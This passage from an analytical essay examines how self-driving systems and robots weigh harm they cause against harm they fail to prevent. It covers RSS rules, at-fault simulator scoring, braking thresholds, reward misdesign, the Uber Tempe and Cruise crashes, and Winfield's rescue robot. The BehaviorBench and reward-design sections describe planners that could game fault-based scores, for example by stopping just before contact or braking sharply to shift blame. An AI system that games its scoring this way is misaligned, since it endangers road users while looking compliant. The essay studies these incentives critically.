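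RSS thus ranks not causing a crash above preventing one, while still making prevention a duty. The car must first keep its own proper response to every road user. Among the manoeuvres that do this, it must choose one that prevents a crash if it can. Speed and comfort come last. RSS uses this priority order rather than an asymmetry weight, so the number of people in danger does not matter. If steering left would protect five people in a drifting minibus but push a motorcyclist off the road, the car may not steer left. The order has the same effect as an infinite weight w between the first two levels, but preventing harm still takes priority over avoiding any delay to the passenger.

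Under the fifth rule, a car "causes" another crash only if it is at fault for it. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² to avoid someone drifting into its lane, and a driver following only 5 metres behind runs into it. The braking was a cause of the second crash in the ordinary sense, but RSS permits it because it stayed within 8 m/s² and the following driver had failed to keep a safe gap. The car must therefore avoid the first crash even if the second is certain.

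The ranking also does not affect who is held responsible after a crash. A road user is responsible if it did not respond properly, which includes failing to take an available evasive manoeuvre. A car that drifts into someone and a car that could have avoided another car drifting towards it but didn't are both responsible, with no difference in degree.

### What the guarantee depends on

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that a car following the model "will never cause an accident". This is close to true by definition, since the model counts a car as causing a crash only if it breaks the model's rules. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules, so the rules do more than assign blame. They intend the definitions to match how people interpret the law, and support this with examples,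 such as a car that rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it. They do not compare how the model assigns blame with how courts do.

Formal checking has confirmed part of the proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving systems, to verify that the rule for following distance prevents collisions, but only for motion along the road.

A proof of this kind does not show that its assumptions are true. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness. If the car must allow for the car in front braking arbitrarily hard, the safe gap at 20 m/s rises from 40 to 65 metres, the same gap it would need behind a stationary car. If it can rely on braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls from 40 to 17 metres. They think regulators should choose the values and could set different ones for robots,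 human drivers and wet roads. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites later work on fitting the parameters to recorded driving and on allowing for uncertain perception.

Hidden road users raise the same problem. A car may assume a maximum speed for anyone it cannot see, so it need not plan for a child sprinting out from behind every parked van. It must drive slowly enough to respond properly to a person moving at that maximum speed. Whoever sets the maximum decides how much the car slows down beside parked cars, and therefore whether hitting the child counts as harm the car caused or harm it failed to prevent.

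A more serious gap is that the fifth rule covers only crashes the car can avoid completely. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, with no room to steer, when a driver doing 5 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of 5 m/s rather than 15. The basic response does not require the car to brake, because the danger arose from the other driver's sideways movement. The fifth rule does not require it either, because braking cannot prevent the crash. Any sensible planner would brake anyway, but because of its ordinary cost function rather than the fault rule.

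In some crashes, nobody is responsible. Suppose a driver approaches a stopped car too fast and swerves around it at the last moment. The driver behind, who kept a safe distance, sees the stopped car only then and cannot avoid hitting it. This second driver responded properly to everything they could see. The swerving driver broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether that driver can be blamed for it. Under an account based on actual causation, that driver could be blamed.

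Mobileye hoped that RSS would lead to a formal "seal of safety", and a presentation published by NIST, the American standards agency, recommended it to regulators as a performance benchmark. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, instead compares the system with a "careful and competent" human driver and prescribes the Fuzzy Safety Model for that driver's braking. The paper treats RSS as a related method and uses it only as a cross-check.

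### At-fault scoring in simulators

Researchers who train driving software usually test it in simulation, where other vehicles may behave strangely or not react at all. Counting every collision would penalise the software for other drivers' mistakes. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving, therefore classifies collisions by fault. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, follow its approach in a new benchmark, BehaviorBench. Their rule depends on how the vehicles are placed and moving at the moment of contact:

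| Situation at contact | At fault? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is stationary | No |
| The other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| The other vehicle is ahead and the tested car is closing on it | Yes |
| The other vehicle is behind | Only if the tested car is changing lanes |
| The contact is from the side | Only if the tested car is changing lanes |
| The other party is a pedestrian or cyclist | Always |

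"Stationary" means slower than 0.1 m/s, "ahead" means within a 60-degree cone in front, and "closing" means the gap is shrinking faster than 0.5 m/s. A car counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and is drifting sideways.

This rule is much easier to compute than RSS because it needs no history or predictions. It also gives different verdicts. In the table below, the car otherwise follows RSS, and the RSS settings are the same as above.

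| Crash | BehaviorBench | RSS |
|---|---|---|
| A car rolls into the tested car, which was stationary but had room to move forward | Not at fault | Responsible |
| A driver cuts in too close for the tested car to avoid a collision | At fault | Not responsible |
| A pedestrian steps out against a red light, too late for the car to stop | At fault | Not responsible |
| The tested car brakes at 10 m/s² for no reason, and the car behind hits it | Not at fault | Responsible |

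In the first row, suppose the other car is 10 metres behind and approaching at a steady 5 m/s. If the tested car starts to accelerate at 2 m/s² half a second later, it avoids the crash by a little over a metre. The fifth RSS rule requires the car to do this if the road ahead is clear, but moving does not improve the score of a planner that minimises only its at-fault rate.

Such a planner would have other bad incentives. It could turn an at-fault collision into a blameless one by stopping just before contact, even across another vehicle's path. It could also brake sharply whenever that was useful, because any impact from behind would be the other driver's fault. It would still have a strong incentive to prevent harm to pedestrians and cyclists, since all contact with them counts. These are predictions from the rule. Distelzweig and colleagues did not compare planners trained with and without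 it, so they did not measure how it changes behaviour.

In practice, little of their system rewards a planner for the distinction. The overall score for a scenario is

(no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (driving quality)

where the first three terms are 0 or 1, and driving quality is a weighted average of comfort, alignment with the lane and position within it. Any collision ends the scenario, though. A car that someone else hits before it reaches the goal has not reached the goal, so it scores 0, just as it would for an at-fault collision. In the overall score, w is therefore 1 for collisions. It is infinite only in the separate at-fault rate, which ignores blameless crashes altogether.

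The training reward does not depend on fault either. It deducts a fixed amount for any collision, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of the car's speed. In the simpler version the fixed amount is 0.5, so the deduction is 1.5 at 10 m/s and 0.5 at a standstill. A car that is hit while stopped loses less because it isn't moving, whether or not it was at fault.

The fault rule could affect the choices of one planner, which combines fixed rules with a learned policy. When all its rule-based options fail, it simulates eight learned actions for one second each and picks the one that does best on a version of the benchmark score. The description of that step lists "collision" but does not specify whether fault matters.

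Distelzweig and colleagues measured how often planners had at-fault collisions in 1,000 difficult scenarios. In the results below, traffic replays recorded paths and does not react to the tested car. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Planner | Reached the goal | At-fault collision | Left the road | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (PDM) | 21.2% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 74.8% |
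| Learned (PPO) | 63.7% | 21.2% | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Hybrid | 57.3% | 14.6% | 0.3% | 27.8% |

The rule-based planner has the lowest at-fault rate, but it rarely reaches its destination. The "anything else" category combines scenarios in which the car ran out of time with those in which it was in a collision that wasn't its fault, so these results can't be used to count the crashes that the planners could have avoided but weren't blamed for. The number may not be small, because a recorded car will drive straight into a tested car that stops in front of it.

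The learned planner's at-fault rate also depended heavily on the traffic. It was 0.5% among copies of itself, 4.0% among cars that followed a simple lane-keeping model and 21.2% among the recorded cars. In a separate test, a policy trained to drive cautiously collided slightly more often than one trained to drive normally. The team suggests that hesitation in dense traffic can provoke crashes. A rule that excuses a car hit from behind would not count some of that harm.

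### Replaying a crash with a careful driver

Xiao and colleagues classify crashes by whether a competent driver would have avoided them. They train a simulated attacker to approach the tested car and collide with it. After each collision, they replay the scene with the attacker on the same path and a reference driver controlling the tested car's speed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, they attribute the original collision to the tested car.

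Suppose the tested car is travelling at 20 m/s and the attacker cuts in 25 metres ahead at a steady 12 m/s. The car takes 2.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the attacker at a relative speed of about 2 m/s. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes equally hard would slow to the attacker's speed while still several metres behind it, so the crash is attributable to the tested car. If the attacker cuts in only 8 metres ahead, the reference driver would crash too, so the crash is not attributable to the tested car. Under the BehaviorBench rule, the tested car would be at fault both times because it drove into a vehicle ahead.

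The attacker deliberately creates the danger in every one of these crashes, so what Xiao and colleagues call responsibility is mostly a failure to prevent harm. Their measure gives that failure full weight if a careful driver would have prevented the harm, and no weight otherwise.

The three reference drivers were the Fuzzy Safety Model, CC-JP (a Japanese model of a careful driver), and a model that brakes according to RSS. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes gently as a gap becomes risky and harder as a crash becomes imminent. The table shows the share of crashes that each model would have avoided.

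| Traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets (used for training the attacker) | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On city streets, all three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and none of them would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which driver the designer picks. That driver serves as the baseline, as a default action would, but represents a standard of skill instead of inaction.

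The percentages describe crashes that the attacker produced, not crashes on real roads, and they depend on how the attacker works. The Fuzzy Safety Model could avoid only 7.3% of the crashes produced by STRIVE, an older attack generator, and 44.8% of those produced by SafeSim, another generator. A developer who counted every collision would have blamed the tested car for all of them, including those the model could not avoid.

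The reference drivers can brake but cannot steer away from the car's original path, so the measure treats crashes that only a swerve would have prevented as unavoidable. This may be why the figures are lowest for roundabouts. The replay also assumes that the attacker would have driven the same way whatever the tested car did. Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles, and say that pedestrians and cyclists would need different rules. So far they have used the measure to produce test cases, not as a reward for the car, so they have no evidence of how a car trained on it would drive.

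### Measuring how much room was left

A replay gives a yes-or-no result for each reference driver. George and colleagues' feasible action space reduction measures degree by counting how many of one road user's safe options another has removed.

In the cut-in example, suppose the tested car can choose any steady acceleration between −8 and 2 m/s² and responds at once. Before the attacker cuts in, every acceleration in that range is safe. If the attacker cuts in with a gap of 25 metres, the car has to brake at 1.3 m/s² or more, which leaves 67% of the range safe, so the attacker's score is 0.33. With a gap of 8 metres, the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the score rises to 0.6.

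This score separates a rude manoeuvre from one that the tested car could hardly escape, and it shows that the car still had most of its options in the first case. But it rates only the attacker, so it does not change if the tested car ignores the 67% of its options that would have been safe. To hold the car responsible for that failure as well, a designer would have to calculate a second score for the car, using a norm such as "slow down for anyone who cuts in" instead of the norm of holding speed.

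### Learning from the safer action

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) applies a measure of avoidable risk while training simulated automated cars to merge from a slip road into traffic that includes human-driven vehicles. Each car is responsible for the risk it could have avoided by acting more safely, whoever created the situation. The measure therefore compares the car's action with a safer one, whereas a side-effect penalty would compare it with doing nothing.

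For each action a car might take, a model generates many possible futures and averages the costs of the worst ones. The cost covers collisions and short times to collision. The method then constructs a safer reference policy:

reference probability of an action ∝ current probability × exp(−β × risk)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and a larger β makes the reference policy favour low-risk actions more strongly. The car's responsibility is the risk of what it actually did minus the average risk under the reference policy, or 0 if this is negative. Teng and colleagues make this comparison separately for each affected car before adding the results, so making one car safer cannot cancel out endangering another.

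Suppose a merging car holds its speed 80% of the time, with a risk of 0.5, and slows down 20% of the time, with a risk of 0.1. At β = 5, the reference policy slows down 65% of the time and has an average risk of 0.24. If the car holds its speed, its responsibility is 0.26.

The reference policy starts from the car's current behavior, so a car that drives very badly can be assigned almost no responsibility. If the car slows down in only 0.1% of cases, the reference policy slows down in 0.7%, and the responsibility for holding speed falls to 0.003, even though slowing down is just as available as before. A larger β reduces this problem. A designer could also compare the car with a fixed standard of driving, as Xiao and colleagues do.

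The method also limits whom a car is responsible for. It counts the risk to another automated car only if a learned model predicts with high confidence that the first car's actions influence the second's behaviour. It has no separate term for the risk to human drivers, who affect the calculation only through the costs assigned to nearby automated cars.

The reward includes a penalty of 1 for any collision, multiplied by a weight, regardless of how responsible each car is. Responsibility matters when an ordinary training update would break the safety limits. The method then looks for a corrected update and requires the cars with more responsibility to reduce their predicted risk by more. It caps each required reduction at a fraction of what one update can achieve, to keep it achievable.

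Teng and colleagues report that, in dense simulated traffic, their system's success rate was 66.04% higher and its crash rate 56.23% lower, in relative terms, than the best competing method on each measure. The system also includes rewards for helping other cars and a model of who influences whom, so these results do not show how much of the improvement came from assigning responsibility.

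## Emergency braking: the cost of a needless stop and of a missed one

A car detects what is in front of it only through sensors, and the shadow of a bridge can look like a stopped vehicle. Fault rules mostly assume that such errors don't happen, but a car can brake for nothing or fail to brake for something real. The penalties a designer assigns to these two mistakes determine how probable an obstacle must be before the car brakes.

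### The braking threshold

Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that a necessary stop adds no loss.

| | Obstacle is real (p) | No obstacle (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | C_needless |
| Drive on | C_missed | 0 |

Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_needless, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Braking is cheaper when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_needless, which rearranges to:

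p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

If a needless stop has a loss of 10 and a missed one has a loss of 1,000, the car should brake when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the designer multiplies the loss for a needless stop by five, this threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. At an estimated probability of 3%, driving on has an expected loss of 30. Braking has an expected loss of 9.7 under the original setting, so the car brakes, and 48.5 under the new one, so it drives on.

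Braking helps less when the car is too close to stop in time. If it would only reduce the collision loss from 1,000 to 600, the benefit is 400, and the probability threshold for braking at the original settings rises to 10/410, or about 2.4%.

### Why this is not the doing/allowing distinction

The factor of five looks like an asymmetry weight, but on Woollard's view such a weight would apply to both mistakes. A needless stop may lead the driver behind to run into the car. Failing to brake for a pedestrian looks like an omission, but the car is already moving and hits her itself, which is why Woollard counts a driver who skids into someone without swerving as doing harm. The weight w therefore multiplies both costs and cancels out. At w = 5, the threshold is 50/(50 + 5,000), which is still about 1%.

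The two costs differ because hitting a person is much worse than stopping for no reason, and they would differ just as much at w = 1. A designer may have other reasons to raise the cost of a needless stop, such as concern that passengers will avoid a car that keeps jolting them. But a designer worried that the sensors report too many phantom obstacles would do better to correct p.

In other situations, the doing/allowing distinction affects how much evidence a system needs before acting. Suppose the parked car from the trailer example estimates a probability p that the trailer is rolling towards the two pedestrians. Pulling out will knock over a passing cyclist whether or not the trailer is rolling, at a loss of w, while staying has an expected loss of 2p. The car pulls out only if p is above w/2, so the threshold is 50% at w = 1 and 75% at w = 1.5.

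Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car is harder to classify, because a person is driving. If the system does not react, it fails to prevent a collision that the driver is about to cause. If it brakes needlessly and someone runs into the car from behind, it started the chain of events. A designer who separates the system from the driver could therefore apply w to needless stops alone, but one who treats the car as a single agent could not.

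### The crash rate that a reward function tolerates

A reward function for a whole trip also sets a penalty for crashing, though its designer may never have worked out what that penalty implies. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a way to calculate the implications. They reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details.

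They compare the total reward, G, for three trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the second, it stays parked, and in the third, it arrives safely. If staying parked scores between the other two, there is some success rate p at which driving and not driving are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

At that point the car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. Multiplying by the length of a trip gives the distance per crash:

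km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × km per trip

In their illustration, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and arriving 10, so p is 0.25. With three crashes for every success, driving and staying parked have the same expected score, and with any fewer, driving scores higher. If trips are 1 km long, the expected scores are equal at one crash every 0.83 km.

Nine of the 10 functions allowed this comparison. Seven of them scored the trip that ends in a crash higher than staying parked, though one of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world standards. The other two scored staying parked higher than a trip certain to end in a crash, but still scored driving higher even when crashes were very frequent.

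| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives | Tolerated distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in CARLA, a simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | Prefers the crash |
| Driving in CARLA by imitation and reinforcement (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | Prefers the crash |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

(For the crowd, the paper prints a crash score of −515.71, which omits the penalty for speed. Its result of 1.02 km matches −2,342.)

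The first function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but a car travelling at 60 km/h gains more than that in a fifth of a second.

Even the strictest of the nine functions, the one for crowds, would allow a crash rate about 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, because they obtained it by multiplying the crash rate of sober teenagers by 37. They also had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several of the functions. Only an enormous error in these assumptions could close a gap of that size.

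The same function can lead a car to brake cautiously at one decision and take a high risk of crashing over a whole trip. In the junction task, each fifth of a second subtracts 0.01, so a needless two-second stop subtracts 0.1. A crash subtracts 10 and also loses the 1 point for arriving. The braking threshold is therefore about 0.9%, close to the first example above. Yet driving scores higher than staying parked if the car completes just over five crossings for each crash, because a parked car uses up the whole time limit and never earns the point. CARLA's function rewards distance, not time, so a short needless stop loses nothing. A car trained on it may brake readily on the road and still begin a trip that is certain to end in a crash.

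One argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained system crashes often. With a realistic penalty, it may score best by not driving at all, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. They object to choosing the final penalty to suit the learning algorithm. All eight teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the complaint that designers of driving systems give too little attention to how they set the reward.

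Knox and colleagues also propose expressing every outcome in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If a needless stop costs $10 on average, including the risk of being hit from behind, and failing to brake for a person would certainly kill them, the car should brake when p is above about one in a million. A ratio of 10 to 1,000 therefore gives far too little weight to failing to stop for a pedestrian, though it might suit a cardboard box that could scratch the bumper. But a car with imperfect sensors would brake almost constantly at that threshold, and Uber's engineers faced a version of this problem.

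### One second of suppressed braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

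Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration greater than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the second began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

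After the second had passed, the car would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | How the software classified the woman | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | An unknown object, not moving | None |
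| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 72 | A bicycle, not moving | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | A bicycle in the car's path | Began suppressing braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
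| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

(The car had started to slow down earlier because it was due to turn at the next junction.)

For more than four seconds, changing the braking costs would probably have made no difference. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A threshold of 1% does not help if the software wrongly puts the probability of a collision near zero. She was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her, and a car travelling at 71 km/h can stop within 28 metres if it brakes at 7 m/s².

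The suppression began when the car was about 22 metres from her. A simple calculation suggests that braking at 7 m/s² immediately from that point would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration, and the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Removing the suppression alone would therefore have helped only a little. After the crash, Uber also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. These figures ignore the extra time she would have had to get clear of a slower car.

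The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and because the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them, mostly because she would have had more time to walk out of the way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance somewhat.

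Uber's design makes more sense if the operator is reliable. With the same costs of 10 for a needless stop and 1,000 for a missed one, suppose an attentive operator would prevent 99% of the collisions that the car fails to brake for. The expected cost of a missed stop then falls to 10, and the threshold for braking rises to 50%. If the operator fails to prevent a third of those collisions, the expected cost is about 333 and the threshold is about 3%. Investigators found that the operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact.

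The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. The agency accepted that a pause before braking might be technically reasonable, since a system under development makes errors, but it objected to combining the pause with not braking when a crash was unavoidable. In terms of the threshold, not braking in that case assigns no value to making a collision less severe, and neither does the fifth RSS rule.

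Uber later removed the suppression and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but this is weak evidence that the original fear was mistaken, because by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h.

The Tempe crash shows that fear of needless braking shaped Uber's design, but it does not show how Uber weighed a needless stop against a missed one. A car that drives on may have a high cost for needless stops, a low estimate of p, or a rule that overrides both. In Tempe, investigators documented a low estimate followed by a rule, along with the reason for the rule. Uber's cost function is not public, and the crash does not reveal the ratio between the two costs, so the evidence does not establish that Uber valued a smooth ride above a pedestrian's life.

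### Needless braking and the American rule

Needless stops can be dangerous too. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking magazine report, describes an investigation that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened in May 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks. The agency had 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle in the road, and some trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026. In comments on a proposed rule for heavy trucks, drivers also said that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends had triggered false activations.

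Complaints like these cannot show how often automatic braking is wrong, since nobody files one when a truck brakes correctly. They also don't show the manufacturer's threshold, because a needless stop can result from either a low threshold or a sensor that registers a shadow as a solid object with high confidence. Uber's records have a similar limitation. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This is consistent with the worry about abrupt braking, but the NTSB does not say how many of the cars had braked unnecessarily.

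Regulators can limit both mistakes without knowing how a manufacturer weighs them. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. As Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a vehicle must avoid hitting another ahead of it at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The standard also includes tests intended to limit false activations (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*).

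These tests set a minimum performance in chosen situations but do not fix the ratio between C_needless and C_missed, so two cars that pass them all may have quite different thresholds on an ordinary road. If a car's sensors are poor, there may be no threshold low enough to pass the collision tests and high enough to pass the false-activation tests. Better sensors widen the range of thresholds that pass.

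Speed makes this harder. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h, four times as far as from 50 km/h, so at the higher speed it must decide while the obstacle is further away, usually with less evidence. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. Its president says that without substantial changes the rule will make cars brake unpredictably and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The Alliance has an interest in a looser rule, but its argument is consistent with the trade-off between needless and missed stops.

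The rule has not yet taken full effect, and its timetable may change. NHTSA left it largely unchanged after carmakers petitioned against it in 2024. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The existing deadlines stand until the agency issues a final rule.

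NHTSA proposed the delay because the technology has improved more slowly than it expected. In its preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Almost all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay would affect only how well it must work. The agency has also invited evidence on the rule, and SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that the agency might reconsider the rule if commenters can show that unexpected braking poses serious risks.

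### A pull-over manoeuvre with a pedestrian under the car

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 involved the opposite mistake, because the car moved when it should have stayed still. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries, which she survived.

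IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. Before that collision, the taxi had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. When the taxi then hit her itself, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software also failed to detect where the woman was and made an error about the taxi's own position.

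The first injury began with another driver, and under a rule such as RSS the taxi would not be responsible for it if it could not have avoided the woman. The dragging happened only because the taxi moved further when it could already have stopped.

Pulling over is normally a sensible default after a minor crash, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Under the braking formula, if blocking the lane has a loss of 10 and dragging someone has a loss of 1,000, the car should move only when the probability that a person is caught under it is below about 1%. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should estimate a probability well above that. But software that has classified the crash as a side impact with another vehicle may estimate a probability of almost zero and move off, even if the losses are set reasonably.

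Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. A document from NHTSA's own investigation quotes the company's admission that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October. The update may have improved detection, raised the penalty for moving or added a simple rule against moving after certain impacts, but the company's cost function is not public.

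There are also reasons for caution about the published account. Cruise paid for it, and Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that produced the main report, has both Cruise and General Motors as clients. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash using the two commissioned reports, notes that Exponent's technical report is partly redacted. The central finding about the pull-over is more reliable than the details, because Cruise had little to gain from admitting it and the recall describes the same fault.

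A side-effect penalty could have missed this harm. If the default action after a collision is to pull over, the baseline already includes the woman's injuries from being dragged, and the taxi receives no penalty for them. The same injuries would count as caused harm if the default were to stay still, because the movement would leave her much worse off than in the baseline. But staying still can also be dangerous, for example when a car has stopped on a level crossing with a train approaching. A safe default after a crash therefore has to depend on where the car is, who may be touching it and how sure the software is of both.

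## Robots told to rescue people

Cruise's taxi would have done less harm by staying still, but staying still may be the most harmful thing a robot beside a drowning person can do. In Isaac Asimov's stories, the first law of robotics forbids robots to hurt people or to let them come to harm "through inaction", so it gives harm that robots fail to prevent the same standing as harm they cause.

A designer can turn Asimov's law into a score by predicting how badly each person will be hurt after each possible action and subtracting that amount, whatever the cause of the harm. This sets the asymmetry weight w to 1. The designer has to include these harms deliberately, because a reward for delivering parcels doesn't include them. If a robot can save one person only by bruising another, the score lets it choose the lesser harm, whereas the law forbids both options.

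### A robot that leaves its route

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that simulates each action it could take next and rates the danger to itself and to a human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, the human is walking towards a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
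| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least danger to the human, whatever the danger to itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human before she reaches the hole.

The bump puts the two clauses of Asimov's law in conflict. If the designer counts the bump as caused harm, weighted by w, and the fall as unprevented harm, the bump scores 4w and the fall scores 10, so the robot would let her fall once w passed 2.5. But if the designer measures harm against what would have happened had the robot stood still, the bump is not a harm, because it leaves her better off, and the weight on caused harm would have no effect.

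Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* argues that robots like this one are easier to build than robots that follow duties, because a simulation can estimate consequences. But the rule contains something like a duty, since the human's safety always takes priority over the robot's own.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A (for Asimov) had to cross a 220 by 180 cm arena and avoid a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot H stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half second, a laptop linked to A simulated about 30 possible actions and predicted the next 10 seconds for both robots, on the assumption that H would keep going straight.

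One part of A's score favoured places near its goal. A second, stronger part favoured places near H, but only when the simulation predicted that H was about to fall into the hole. A rescued H by driving into H's path, so that H's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, diverted H and continued to its goal in every run. In a third trial, two robots headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, A saved both robots in 3 (9%), one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one about 58% of the time.

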